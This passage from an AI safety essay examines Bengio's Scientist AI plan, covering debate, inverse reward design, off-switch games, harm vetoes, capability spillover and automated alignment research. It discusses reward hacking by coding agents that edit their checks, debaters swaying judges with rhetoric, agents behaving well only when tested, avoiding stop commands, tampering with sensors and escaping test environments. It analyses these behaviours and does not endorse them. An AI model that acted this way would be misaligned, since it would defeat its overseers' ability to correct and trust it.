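Sealed results are also compatible with consequence-invariance. If an experiment ended before the predictor gave its forecast, the forecast could not have influenced the result. Developers can therefore use the result to choose between versions of the predictor without rewarding influence over events. Once they have used a result this way, they need new results for a fair test.

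Since some agents are too dangerous to test, developers should include the most unfamiliar designs that they can try safely.

### Debate and human review

When no experiment can settle a question, people have to evaluate the reasoning behind a forecast. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to help them do this when the subject is beyond their expertise. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them.

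The debaters should be separate from the predictor, because rewarding it for persuading a judge would violate consequence-invariance.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about. They collected 507 human judgments and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

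The judges chose between two statements, so 57.6% is only a little better than a coin flip. If a judge is right that often on both true and false claims, a favorable verdict would raise the probability that a claim is true from 80% to about 84%. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

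Debaters can also win by rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. Some debaters used tricks such as jargon, extra length or fallacious arguments, which shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward their side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only versions that had swayed at least one AI judge, so randomly chosen tricks might have less effect, but a debater trained to win would also look for tricks that work.

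Training can produce this behavior without anyone intending it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong solutions accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy by about 2 points. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because in early trials it won almost every time by writing at length.

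A stronger predictor may also be harder to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often, but all four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger. Discussion among AI models is a poor substitute for a debate before a separate judge, because Fortuna and Bertalanič found that three rounds of discussion cut the models' disagreement by 93% but left their shared error unchanged.

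Human reviewers add some independence. Spiro cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, ten people would be worth about 3.6 independent ones. The human crowd in that study was more accurate than the best model, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 (lower is better). But before ChatGPT's release, people's biases across five subject areas closely resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87, though from only five data points). A predictor that learned from human writing may therefore share some of its reviewers' mistakes. Reviewers should examine raw results as well as summaries, especially when AI agents wrote the summaries.

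### One forecast and four checks

Suppose a laboratory wants coding agents that do not edit the automated checks on their work. The predictor gives a 95% probability that agents trained with method M will edit those checks in fewer than 1% of ordinary tasks. In past tests with hidden results, only 80% of forecasts given 95% came true, so the laboratory starts with a probability of 80%.

It runs the easy checks first, asking about the opposite claim and about other limits, such as 0.5% and 5%, to see whether the answers are consistent. It then consults a predictor from another developer. If each predictor endorses 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second will endorse about 60% of the false claims that the first endorsed.

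Next, a panel of people judges a debate about the forecast. The panel's accuracy in the table is roughly what weighted voting reached in Carro and colleagues' study. Finally, the laboratory trains small agents with M and gives them 1,000 tasks, without showing the results to either predictor. The other pass rates are assumptions, and each rate for false claims covers only the false claims that passed every earlier check.

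| Check | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 95% | 80% | 83% |
| Second predictor | 90% | 60% | 88% |
| Panel after a debate | 65% | 35% | 93% |
| Experiment with hidden results | 90% | 20% | 98% |

The experiment is the most informative check. If it failed, the probability would fall from 93% to 62%, and the laboratory should find out why before training a larger agent.

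With 1,000 tasks, an agent that edits the checks 2% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of appearing to meet the limit, so most of the 20% chance that a false claim passes comes from possible differences between the experiment and ordinary work. If the agents could recognize the experiment and behaved well only during it, false claims might pass 90% of the time, and a pass would leave the probability at 93%. It is better to hold the debate before the experiment, because the debater arguing against the forecast may point out this problem while the laboratory can still change the tasks.

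## Setting an agent's objective from uncertainty about human intentions

A predictor only answers questions, however well it does on outside checks. To turn it into an agent, developers have to connect its answers to actions and specify what those actions should achieve. The plan's sixth premise is that they can give the agent a good objective. One approach is to leave the objective uncertain. The predictor estimates what people probably intend, and the agent chooses actions that do well across the plausible intentions.

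### From probabilities to a policy

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that anyone with an honest predictor can get a policy from it by asking "agentic questions". One such question is how likely a given action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A scaffold could list possible actions, query the predictor about each, and take the action with the highest probability.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the general rule for an agent that maximizes utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is:

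π* ∈ argmax_π E_{τ∼Q_π}[u(τ)]

Here π is a policy, τ is a possible course of events, Q_π gives the probability of each τ if the agent follows π, and u is the utility. The rule selects a policy with the highest average utility. The predictor can supply Q_π, but u has to come from another source. If u is 1 when both goals are met and 0 otherwise, the rule amounts to Bengio's question.

That choice of u makes a disaster no worse than a failed task. Suppose one action achieves the user's goal 99% of the time and is safe 97% of the time, while another achieves it 90% of the time and is safe 99.9% of the time. If success and safety are independent, the chance of both is 96% for the first action and 90% for the second. The agent would therefore take the first, although it is 30 times as likely to do harm. To prevent this, developers need a separate limit on harm or a utility that gives harm more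 weight.

An agent with a limit on harm also needs a conservative default action for when its proposed action looks too risky, as Bengio and colleagues note in their 2026 paper. A system that answers questions can stay silent, but an agent halfway through moving a database may do more damage by stopping than by finishing, so someone has to choose the default for each kind of task.

Querying the predictor about every possible plan becomes impractical as plans get longer. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 plans. A network trained to propose good actions directly would avoid most of this search, but developers would then have to train a policy as well as a predictor.

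### The agentic Scientist AI

Bengio described such a system, the agentic Scientist AI, in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on April 16, 2026 (80000_Hours, 2026). One network would serve as both policy and guardrail. He said he could reuse the mathematics of the predictor's safety argument with a modified training method, and that the chance of the agent achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal would be exponentially small. He expected the agent to need about as much computing power as the leading models, which LawZero could not afford by itself.

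As of early December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published this mathematics. The July safety paper lists safety cases for agents built on the predictor as future work. When LawZero announced the paper, it described agentic extensions as a current research direction.

The safety argument for the predictor may not carry over easily to agents, because it depends on training that contains no signal pointing toward dangerous behavior. An agent chooses actions because they serve a goal, and harmful actions sometimes serve it well. If a user wants higher profits, concealing a product defect may raise them, so a search for profitable actions can find concealment even if nothing went wrong in training. Bengio answers that the training objective penalizes departures from the Bayesian predictor, including those that would let harmful actions past the guardrail. Safety then depends largely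 on how accurately the guardrail estimates the risk of the actions the policy favors, and a search tends to favor actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

An agent built this way would still have an advantage over one trained by reward. Its goal would be a sentence that people can read and change, and the predictor would interpret that sentence at each decision. In the earlier coding example, the scaffold could query the predictor about whether an action will produce a working program instead of whether it will pass the automated checks. Developers would lose part of this advantage if they trained a network to propose actions directly, since the network might learn a different goal from the written one.

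### Acting on several readings of an instruction

Goals stated in ordinary language are often ambiguous. Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up a project folder. The agent can delete all the old files (action A) or move them to an archive (action B). The value of each action depends on what the user meant.

| What the user wants | Probability | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much free space as possible | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
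| A tidy folder | 0.3 | 8 | 5 |
| No duplicates, with the old files kept for an audit | 0.1 | −100 | 0 |

An agent that acted on the likeliest reading would delete the files. An agent that averaged over the readings would archive them:

- A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1.6
- B: 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.1

Asking the user first is better still. The agent would then delete the files under the first two readings and archive them under the third, for an average value of 8.4. If interrupting the user reduces that value by 1, asking is worth 7.4.

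The choice between A and B depends heavily on the probability of the third reading, the least likely one. If that probability fell to 0.02 and the first reading's rose to 0.68, A would be worth 7.2 and B about 5.6, so an agent that could not ask should delete the files. An agent that could ask still should, because asking would be worth 8.2. Compared with deleting the files immediately, asking always loses 1 but avoids a loss of 100 if the third reading is right, so asking is better whenever that reading has a probability above 1%.

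A predictor that gave the third reading a probability of 0.5% when the evidence supported 10% would therefore lead the agent to delete the files without asking. Developers can't easily check for such errors, because nobody can observe intentions directly. They can compare the predictor's estimates with what users later say they meant, but they need thousands of instructions to check the estimate for a reading that comes up once in 200.

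The values matter as much as the probabilities. If losing the audit files counted as a loss of 10 instead of 100, A would be worth 7.4 and would beat B. The predictor could estimate what the user would pay to avoid the loss, but someone has to decide whether willingness to pay is the right measure.

### Inferring intentions from a written objective

The probabilities in the table have to come from evidence about the user. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) showed how to infer what a designer wants from the reward function they wrote. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and higher numbers are better. Ordinary agents take that function as the definition of their goal, whereas the paper's method treats it as evidence about the goal, to be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The Scientist AI's contextualization would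 similarly record that the user said "clean up the folder" and leave what the user wants as a hidden variable.

Their model assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behavior in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

The symbols have the following meanings:

- w* is the true objective, a list of weights on features such as time spent on grass.
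- w̃ is the objective that the designer wrote.
- M̃ is the training environment.
- ξ is the path the robot takes there when it follows w̃, and φ(ξ) lists the features of that path, so w* · φ(ξ) is the path's true value.
- β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true objective:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) · P(w*)

Suppose a designer tests a robot on maps with only dirt and grass, and chooses the objective "avoid grass" over the only alternative, "ignore grass". Three candidates for the true objective are equally likely. In the first two, grass is bad, and they differ only in whether lava is harmless or disastrous. In both, "avoid grass" leads to a path worth 2 and "ignore grass" to a path worth 0. In the third, grass and lava are both harmless, so detours waste time, and "avoid grass" leads to a path worth 1 and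 "ignore grass" to a path worth 2.

With β = 1, the designer would write "avoid grass" 88% of the time under each of the first two candidates and 27% of the time under the third. The posterior probabilities are 43%, 43% and 13%. With β = 5, the third candidate's probability falls to 0.3%, but the first two remain equally likely. The designer's maps had no lava, so the written objective provides no evidence about lava, and a robot that encounters some has good reason to go around it.

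Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that inferred the true objective and planned cautiously went into lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method helped even when the robot had no lava sensor and lava produced only unfamiliar readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted everything into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots went wrong because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target. For the cautious robots, the inference was harder because it relied on paths planned over terrain the classifier had already sorted.

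These results involve simulated designers and simple rewards. The method also requires the true objective, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. In the folder example, an agent that had never considered an audit could not give that reading any probability.

More instructions can narrow down what a person intends. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, and the method combines them as independent pieces of evidence about what the designer wants. If one reward function favors an interpretation by 3 to 1 and another favors it by 2 to 1, together they favor it by 6 to 1. Multiplying the odds this way overstates the evidence if the designer made the same oversight both times.

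### What behavior cannot reveal

The model's value of β is an assumption about people. If β were −1, designers would tend to write the worse of the two objectives. The same instruction to avoid grass would then imply a 75% probability that grass is harmless.

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this problem, showing that any pattern of behavior is compatible with many combinations of preferences and ways of deciding. Someone who always orders coffee may like coffee and choose well, or may like tea and choose badly every time, and watching more orders would not show which. They also showed that favoring simple explanations does not solve the problem, since some absurd combinations are about as simple as the sensible ones. This matters for the Scientist AI because its prior favors short theories.

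The predictor would need an assumption about how behavior relates to preferences even though its data would include interviews, psychological experiments and records of what people regretted, as well as choices. Answering an interviewer is also behavior, and it is informative about preferences only if people usually know what they want and say so. The theorem still allows preferences to be inferred if somebody supplies an assumption of this kind. Most people would accept a modest one, such as that calm and informed statements about one's own wishes are right more often than not. Developers could write down the assumption they used, and critics could dispute it.

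Systematic mistakes are harder to handle. A man who buys lottery tickets every week may enjoy the thrill or may overestimate his chance of winning. An agent should buy him tickets in the first case and explain the odds in the second. The agent could get good evidence by telling him the odds and seeing whether he keeps buying, though this would be inconclusive if he finds the odds hard to grasp. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and does not cover consistent biases.

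### Assistance games

An agent that treats instructions as evidence has a reason to collect more. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell formalized this in 2016 as a game between a person and an agent, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The agent acts to maximize

E[Σ_t γ^t · R(s_t, h_t, a_t; θ)]

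At time t, s_t is the state of the world, h_t is the person's action and a_t is the agent's. The parameter θ represents what the person wants, R is the shared reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The average is over the agent's beliefs about θ.

The agent can now learn what the person wants from their actions. If the person restores a deleted file, the agent learns that some old files matter. The person also has a reason to teach the agent, for example by demonstrating the task slowly the first time.

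*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same researchers, applies this idea to shutdown. The agent can take an action whose value U it doesn't know, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person knows U and allows the action only when U is positive, letting the person decide is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as much as acting or switching off is worth. For deleting the files in the folder example, acting is worth −1.6, switching off is worth 0, and letting the user decide is worth 8.4. The agent accepts oversight because oversight helps it achieve the user's goal.

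### Agents with no reason to defer

This argument for oversight depends on the agent being uncertain. If U is positive under every reading the agent considers, then E[max(U, 0)] equals E[U], so letting the user decide gains nothing, and it lowers the expected value if the user sometimes makes mistakes.

Suppose the agent gives the audit reading a probability of only 0.1% and the first reading 69.9%, and the user makes the right decision 90% of the time. Acting is worth 9.3 and letting the user decide is worth 8.4, so the agent deletes the files without consulting anyone. This is sensible if 0.1% is the right probability. But if the right probability is 10%, acting is worth −1.6 and letting the user decide is worth about 6.6. The agent stops deferring when it is confident, even if its confidence is misplaced, which is when people most need it to defer.

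An agent may not defer to people even if it remains uncertain about what they want. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from them, it would gain nothing by consulting them again, so it would act on its average estimate of their wishes, even over their objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the related point that, in planning, an agent that maximizes expected reward and cannot learn more acts exactly as if it were certain of the average reward function.

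Developers can respond by making deference independent of the agent's calculations. The scaffold could include a stop command that takes effect regardless of the predictor's estimates, and the guardrail could treat any loss of people's ability to shut the agent down as a harm. This is easier with a scaffold than with a single trained network because people can read the code that carries out the command.

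Giving the user a fixed stop command does not remove the agent's incentive to avoid being stopped. If an interrupted task counts as a failure, actions that finish before the user can react will score higher. The scaffold could instead query the predictor for the probability that each action succeeds if nobody gives the stop command. That would remove the benefit of preventing the command, but it would also remove any reason to keep the command working, so the guardrail would have to protect the command.

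### Averages, worst cases and vetoes

Averaging lets a large enough benefit under likely readings outweigh a disaster under an unlikely one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more cautious rule. Their robot drew a sample of possible objectives from the posterior and took the path with the best value under the worst of them:

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_w w · φ(ξ)

In the folder example, the worst result is −100 for deleting the files and 0 for archiving them. The rule therefore selects archiving, and would do so even if the audit reading had a probability of 0.1%, as long as the sample included it. But a robot using this rule avoids everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

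The worst-case rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Suppose developers add 200 to both values under the audit reading, making them 100 for deletion and 200 for archiving. Archiving is still better by 100 under that reading, and its lead under the average rule is unchanged. But the worst value is now 8 for deletion and 5 for archiving, so the worst-case rule switches to deletion. To avoid this, developers have to measure values against a reference point. The reference that worked best in the grid world was the robot's typical result in training.

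A veto applies caution only to harm. It blocks any action that is too likely to do harm under any reading whose probability is above a set minimum. The agent then chooses among the remaining actions by their average value across the readings. With a minimum of 5%, the audit reading would block deletion if its probability were 10%, but not if it were 2%.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he does not need a mathematical definition of harm, because the predictor's estimates would account for ambiguity. If a statement about harm has several interpretations, its estimated probability moves away from 0 and 1, and the system will probably reject the request. The estimate is a form of average over the interpretations, so if an action is certainly harmful under an interpretation that has a 10% probability of being correct, and harmless otherwise, the estimated risk is 10%.

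Because the guardrail in the 2026 paper measures changes in log-odds, it makes this average behave much like a veto when the background risk is low. With a threshold of 1 and a background risk of 0.1%, it would block an action once the estimated risk reached 0.27%. A reading with a probability of about 0.2% would be enough to block the action. With a background risk of 5%, the reading would need a probability of about 8%. The guardrail would therefore block actions at even a very small probability of a rare disaster, but allow a larger probability of misreadings that cause everyday harm.

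### A bound on the true risk

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) made the argument for a veto mathematical by proving a bound on the true probability of harm. The bound holds even though nobody knows which theory of the world is true.

Their method ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Let P(i*) be the prior probability of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of failure that the developers accept. If α is less than δ · P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

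P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory i) among the theories kept

An action that is safe enough under every theory kept is then safe enough in reality. The proof has three steps:

1. As data from the true theory come in, the reciprocal of that theory's posterior probability does not rise on average.
2. It follows that the true theory's posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ · P(i*).
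3. If it never does, the posterior always stays above α. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, the true theory always meets the condition for being kept, so the highest estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

The bound holds while the agent's actions change the data it receives. A simpler result in the paper requires data drawn independently from a fixed source, which an active agent would not have.

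If the readings in the folder example were complete theories, their fractions would be 1, one-third (0.3 out of 0.9) and one-tenth. With a prior of 10% for the true theory and a δ of 5%, α would have to be below 0.5%, so the method would keep all three. This seems reasonable, but a realistic theory of the world would have a far smaller prior. If the prior halves with each bit and the true theory is 30 bits long, its prior is about one in a billion, and α would have to be below about 5 in 100 billion. A vast number of far-fetched theories could then block an action, and the agent might be unable to do anything. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem in the 2024 paper. They also leave open how to find the most cautious theory quickly and how to allow for a network's errors in estimating the posterior.

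They tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Payoffs followed a hidden pattern, and the machine exploded if one was too high. Each game lasted up to 25 plays, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting. With a very small α, the veto blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail based on the posterior average, though sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The experiment therefore gives no general reason to prefer the veto.

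The limit on risk per action also mattered. Even with a guardrail that used the true pattern, many explosions occurred when the limit was 10% per play. If every play carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 plays would be 93%.

A veto has a clearer advantage when the evidence cannot distinguish between two readings. In the 2024 paper, one theory describes the harm that occurs and another describes the harm that the sensors record. Both fit the data equally well as long as the sensors work, so with a small enough α, the method will very probably keep both. If tampering with the sensors counts as harm under the true theory, the veto can block the first attempt. The coding agent has the same problem, because working programs and passed checks earned the same reward throughout training. A veto could stop the agent from editing the checks without anyone having to determine which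 goal the training data favored.

### Whose intentions

So far the agent has had one user with one intention. Suppose instead that a team shares the folder, and 60%, 30% and 10% of its members want each respective result. The averages are the same as before, but a tenth of the team is now certain to lose 100 if the agent deletes the files. Asking everyone no longer settles what to do, because their answers conflict. The team could add up the gains and losses, hold a vote, or let anyone veto a deletion. The predictor can forecast how people would react to each rule, but choosing one is a normative decision.

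The scaffold must also specify whose instructions count. *Math for AI safety* describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent, not a human, gave it to them. Contextualization may help because it would record a command from an unknown source only as something the source said. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection against planted instructions but leave the question to future work.

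An agent that infers users' intentions accurately will also serve bad intentions better. The separate safety goal is meant to block harmful actions regardless of what the user wants. It protects other people from a user, but not from whoever controls the scaffold. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. He argues that preventing such a seizure will take international agreements on who may direct these systems.

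## How answers about agent design can also advance AI capabilities

Whoever controls the scaffold also decides which questions the predictor answers, and questions about how to build a safe agent are often also about how to build a powerful one. The plan's seventh premise is that the plan does more good than harm, and one possible harm is that the predictor's answers make agents more capable without making them safer.

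Predicting whether an agent is safe usually requires predicting what it is able to do. Suppose a predictor estimates that two agent designs each have a 40% chance of trying to escape from a test environment, and that the first has a 10% chance of escaping and the second a 30% chance. If agents escape only when they try, the first would succeed in a quarter of its attempts and the second in three-quarters. A developer who asked only about safety would therefore also learn which agent would be better at hacking.

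The predictor's answers can advance AI capabilities in three ways. They can improve training methods, they can amount to plans that include building an agent, and outsiders can turn a stream of them into their own agent.

### Answers that improve training methods

A laboratory might ask, "Will method M reduce deception without lowering scores on coding tasks?" This is a reasonable safety question, because companies are unlikely to adopt a method that makes their product worse. But a laboratory that asks it about many methods also learns which ones raise coding scores.

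Existing forecasters serve both alignment and capabilities research. Wen and colleagues tested one system on ideas about alignment, reasoning, agents and efficient language models. They suggest it could also provide the reward for training models that generate research ideas.

Forecasts can be useful even if they are not very accurate. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted which of two machine-learning solutions would do better and were right 61.5% of the time. An agent that used such predictions to choose which solutions to run converged six times as fast as agents that relied on running solutions, and its results were 6% better. The model in *MLE-World* (2026) predicts what a program will print, including error messages, so an agent can fix a mistake without having to run the program first. If the model's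 confidence is low, the agent runs the program instead of relying on the prediction.

Suppose one idea in ten improves training, and a predictor labels 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the others as promising. A laboratory that tests every idea needs ten experiments per success on average, while one that tests only the promising ideas needs about three.

The system could answer the part of the laboratory's question about deception and withhold the answer about coding scores. The laboratory would not know whether the method was usable, but it could find out by running an ordinary benchmark. Some safety gains can't be separated from capability gains. In the earlier coding example, an agent that repairs the program instead of editing the automated checks is both safer and a better product. A rule against every answer that might improve a training method would exclude most alignment questions.

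### Plans that include building an agent

Critics object that an oracle without goals may still recommend building a system that has them. If someone asks it how to cure cancer, the most promising plan may be to build an agent that does the research.

The predictor can give this answer without preferring agents. Suppose a user asks what would probably have happened if researchers found a cure for cancer within five years. In 5% of the predicted futures, capable agents direct cancer research and have a 20% chance of finding a cure. In the other 95%, people direct it and have a 1% chance. The overall chance of a cure is about 2%, but agents direct the research in 51% of the futures with a cure. An honest answer would therefore make building an agent look like the leading option.

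Bengio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that asking for plans may bring back some of the dangers of agents, because picking plans that are likely to succeed can resemble maximizing a reward. They suggest that the guardrail reject questions whose premise is extremely improbable, since a strange or harmful plan may be the only way to satisfy it. A 1% cutoff would still allow the question about cancer, but a 5% cutoff would block it, along with many legitimate questions about hard problems.

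Withholding answers is easiest on this route because the plan usually includes building an agent as a step. The scaffold could also ask the predictor whether each step would create a system that selects actions to achieve goals, which could catch a step described only as "run an optimization program".

In medicine, blocking these plans may do little harm if the next-best plan is nearly as good. In alignment research, blocking them would defeat the purpose. Developers would need an exception for work on safe agents, and the protection would then depend on who could use the exception.

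### Outsiders who build an agent from the answers

The 2025 paper also warns that bad actors could turn the Scientist AI into an unguarded agent. They would repeatedly ask it what to do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, and add the result to the next question. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, but each new question can include the whole history. One such question, which looks harmless by itself, might be "Given everything that has happened so far, which of these ten actions is most likely to double the account's balance by Friday?"

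The 80,000 Hours interviewer raised the criticism that an oracle is too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio replied that he plans to convert it himself while preserving the safety properties. His reply applies to developers who keep the guardrail, and he conceded that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove it.

If the predictor runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can watch for questions that contain long histories of actions and results, and can limit the number of questions. A limit of 100 questions a day would hold an outsider's agent to ten steps a day if it asks ten questions per step. A safety researcher with 1,000 designs to score would need ten days, which is inconvenient but much easier to tolerate. However, people could get around the limit by using many accounts, and it would not affect anyone who stole the predictor's weights.

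Outsiders could also make a rough copy of the predictor. Mule and colleagues trained a model with only 8 billion parameters to compare research ideas, using 10,619 pairs of ideas with known winners. An outsider could collect a similar number of answers from the predictor and train a small model on them. The copy would make some of the same mistakes and would have no guardrail.

### Restraints and their weak points

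The guardrail, a second instance of the Scientist AI that checks answers before their release, works best on answers that are dangerous by themselves, such as instructions for building a bomb. It is harder to use against answers that speed up AI progress. If the designers list faster progress as a harm, the guardrail will block much of alignment research. If they list only an eventual result, such as people losing control of AI, one answer about training will barely change the probability of that result, so the guardrail is unlikely to block it.

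Answers that are harmless individually can also be dangerous together. Suppose a dangerous agent requires 20 design insights and does not work if any is missing. The first 19 answers add almost no immediate risk, and the last one adds nearly all of it. A guardrail with access to the earlier answers could block the last. But in the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the history of past questions is an optional input to the guardrail. One option they leave for future work is to reset the risk budget after each episode, which would let a user spread the 20 questions over 20 sessions. Even a guardrail with a complete history could fail if the user opened 20 accounts or found the last insight in a published paper.

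Refusals can reveal information too, because the guardrail checks each answer and not just the question. If a user asks how well each of 100 designs would perform and the system refuses to answer for three, those three are probably the most powerful. The developer could avoid this leak by making the system refuse whole topics, but that would block more harmless answers.

Another restraint is to limit who may question the predictor. Companies and governments already limit access to whole models. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners" in June, while a US export-control directive kept Anthropic's Fable 5 from the public. Similar limits on a predictor would stop many outsiders from building agents with it. But the people best placed to turn an answer about training into a stronger agent work at leading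 laboratories, which would probably keep their access. The limits could also exclude independent researchers who might have found the predictor's mistakes.

The 2025 paper also suggests narrow models, which would learn from a more powerful Scientist AI but know about only one field. A narrow model for cancer research might know little about building agents. Restricting a model to one field helps much less with alignment, because the relevant field is machine learning itself. Narrow training may also produce broader abilities than intended. Mule and colleagues trained their model on comparisons from language research, and its skill carried over to other areas, including speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. However, they started from a general language model, so a model trained from scratch on one field might transfer less.

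### Whether safety or capability gains more

A trustworthy predictor arguably helps safety research more than capabilities research, because good evaluation is what safety research lacks most. Mule and colleagues point out that AI systems can now generate hundreds of research ideas, so finding the good ones is harder than coming up with more. A capabilities researcher can usually test an idea by training a model and running a benchmark, so a predictor mainly saves time and money. When a safety experiment would be too dangerous to run, however, a good forecast could be the best evidence available.

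AI is also already speeding up capability research a great deal. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reported that the vast majority of people its author meets at leading laboratories write code entirely through AI systems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the development of new models. Anthropic estimates that people make less than a tenth of the decisions about the direction of its incremental research. If capability research will advance quickly anyway, a predictor adds less to the danger.

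The predictor might help AI systems invent new training methods, which they still do badly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that the training methods invented by recent models achieved at most 15% of the gain from a recent human method. A predictor that picks out promising ideas would help AI systems that can run many experiments but have trouble finding a good new method.

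The main argument that a predictor would help capabilities research more than alignment research is that capability results are easier to measure. Forecasters learn from past results, and there are many benchmark scores to learn from. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested how much AI models could shorten the time it takes to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip, a task chosen partly because it is very well defined. There is no equally clear score for whether an agent will remain honest when nobody can check its work.

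Safety research also benefits from good measures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents found methods that beat the best human ideas for seven alignment failures. Whether a predictor helps safety as much as capabilities therefore depends on whether its accuracy extends to safety questions that nobody can score. If it were right 77% of the time about benchmarks but only 52% of the time about agents' goals, it would be useful to capability researchers but give safety researchers almost nothing. Most successes so far are on questions with clear scores, so capability gains will probably come first.

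Methods developed for safety can also make AI systems more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was developed partly to teach AI systems goals that people find hard to specify, and it became a standard step in making chatbots useful. Kenton and colleagues added a critic to keep a judge reliable, and the critic also made the model they were training better at mathematics. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he expects the Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same data and computing power, because it should reason better and learn more about causes.

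Bengio regards it as an advantage that safety research can also improve capabilities, because companies are more likely to adopt a safe method if it also improves their products. This argument holds when the extra capability comes only with the safer design, since a company that wants the better reasoning Bengio's method offers would also have to adopt its honest training. It does not apply to advice that improves any agent, such as a more efficient learning schedule. Before publishing an answer about a method, developers could ask the predictor how much the method would improve an agent trained without any safety measures. If it would improve that agent as much as a safe one, they would have a reason to keep the answer private.

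## Predictors compared with automated alignment researchers

Developers can limit how much a predictor speeds up AI progress by keeping some of its answers private. But the seventh premise also requires the plan to be better than the alternatives, and the most important alternative is having AI agents do alignment research themselves. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes methods, runs experiments and writes up the results. Such agents already exist, and several groups have measured what they can do.

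### Handing the research to agents

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe this plan in order to criticize it in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They draw on proposals by Jan Leike in 2022 and by Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer in 2025. In their sketch, AI development produces a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on how to align Agent N+1. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely it is that Agent N+1 is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, and it helps to align Agent N+2.

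In the early rounds, agents write code, run experiments and look for misbehavior, while people choose the research directions and weigh the evidence. In later rounds, agents also invent research methods and metrics and draft the safety assessments, and people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. The plan requires a first agent that is not scheming, and steps small enough that each agent can do the research needed for the next. Because each agent helps certify its successor, the plan has the same weaknesses as a chain of predictors.

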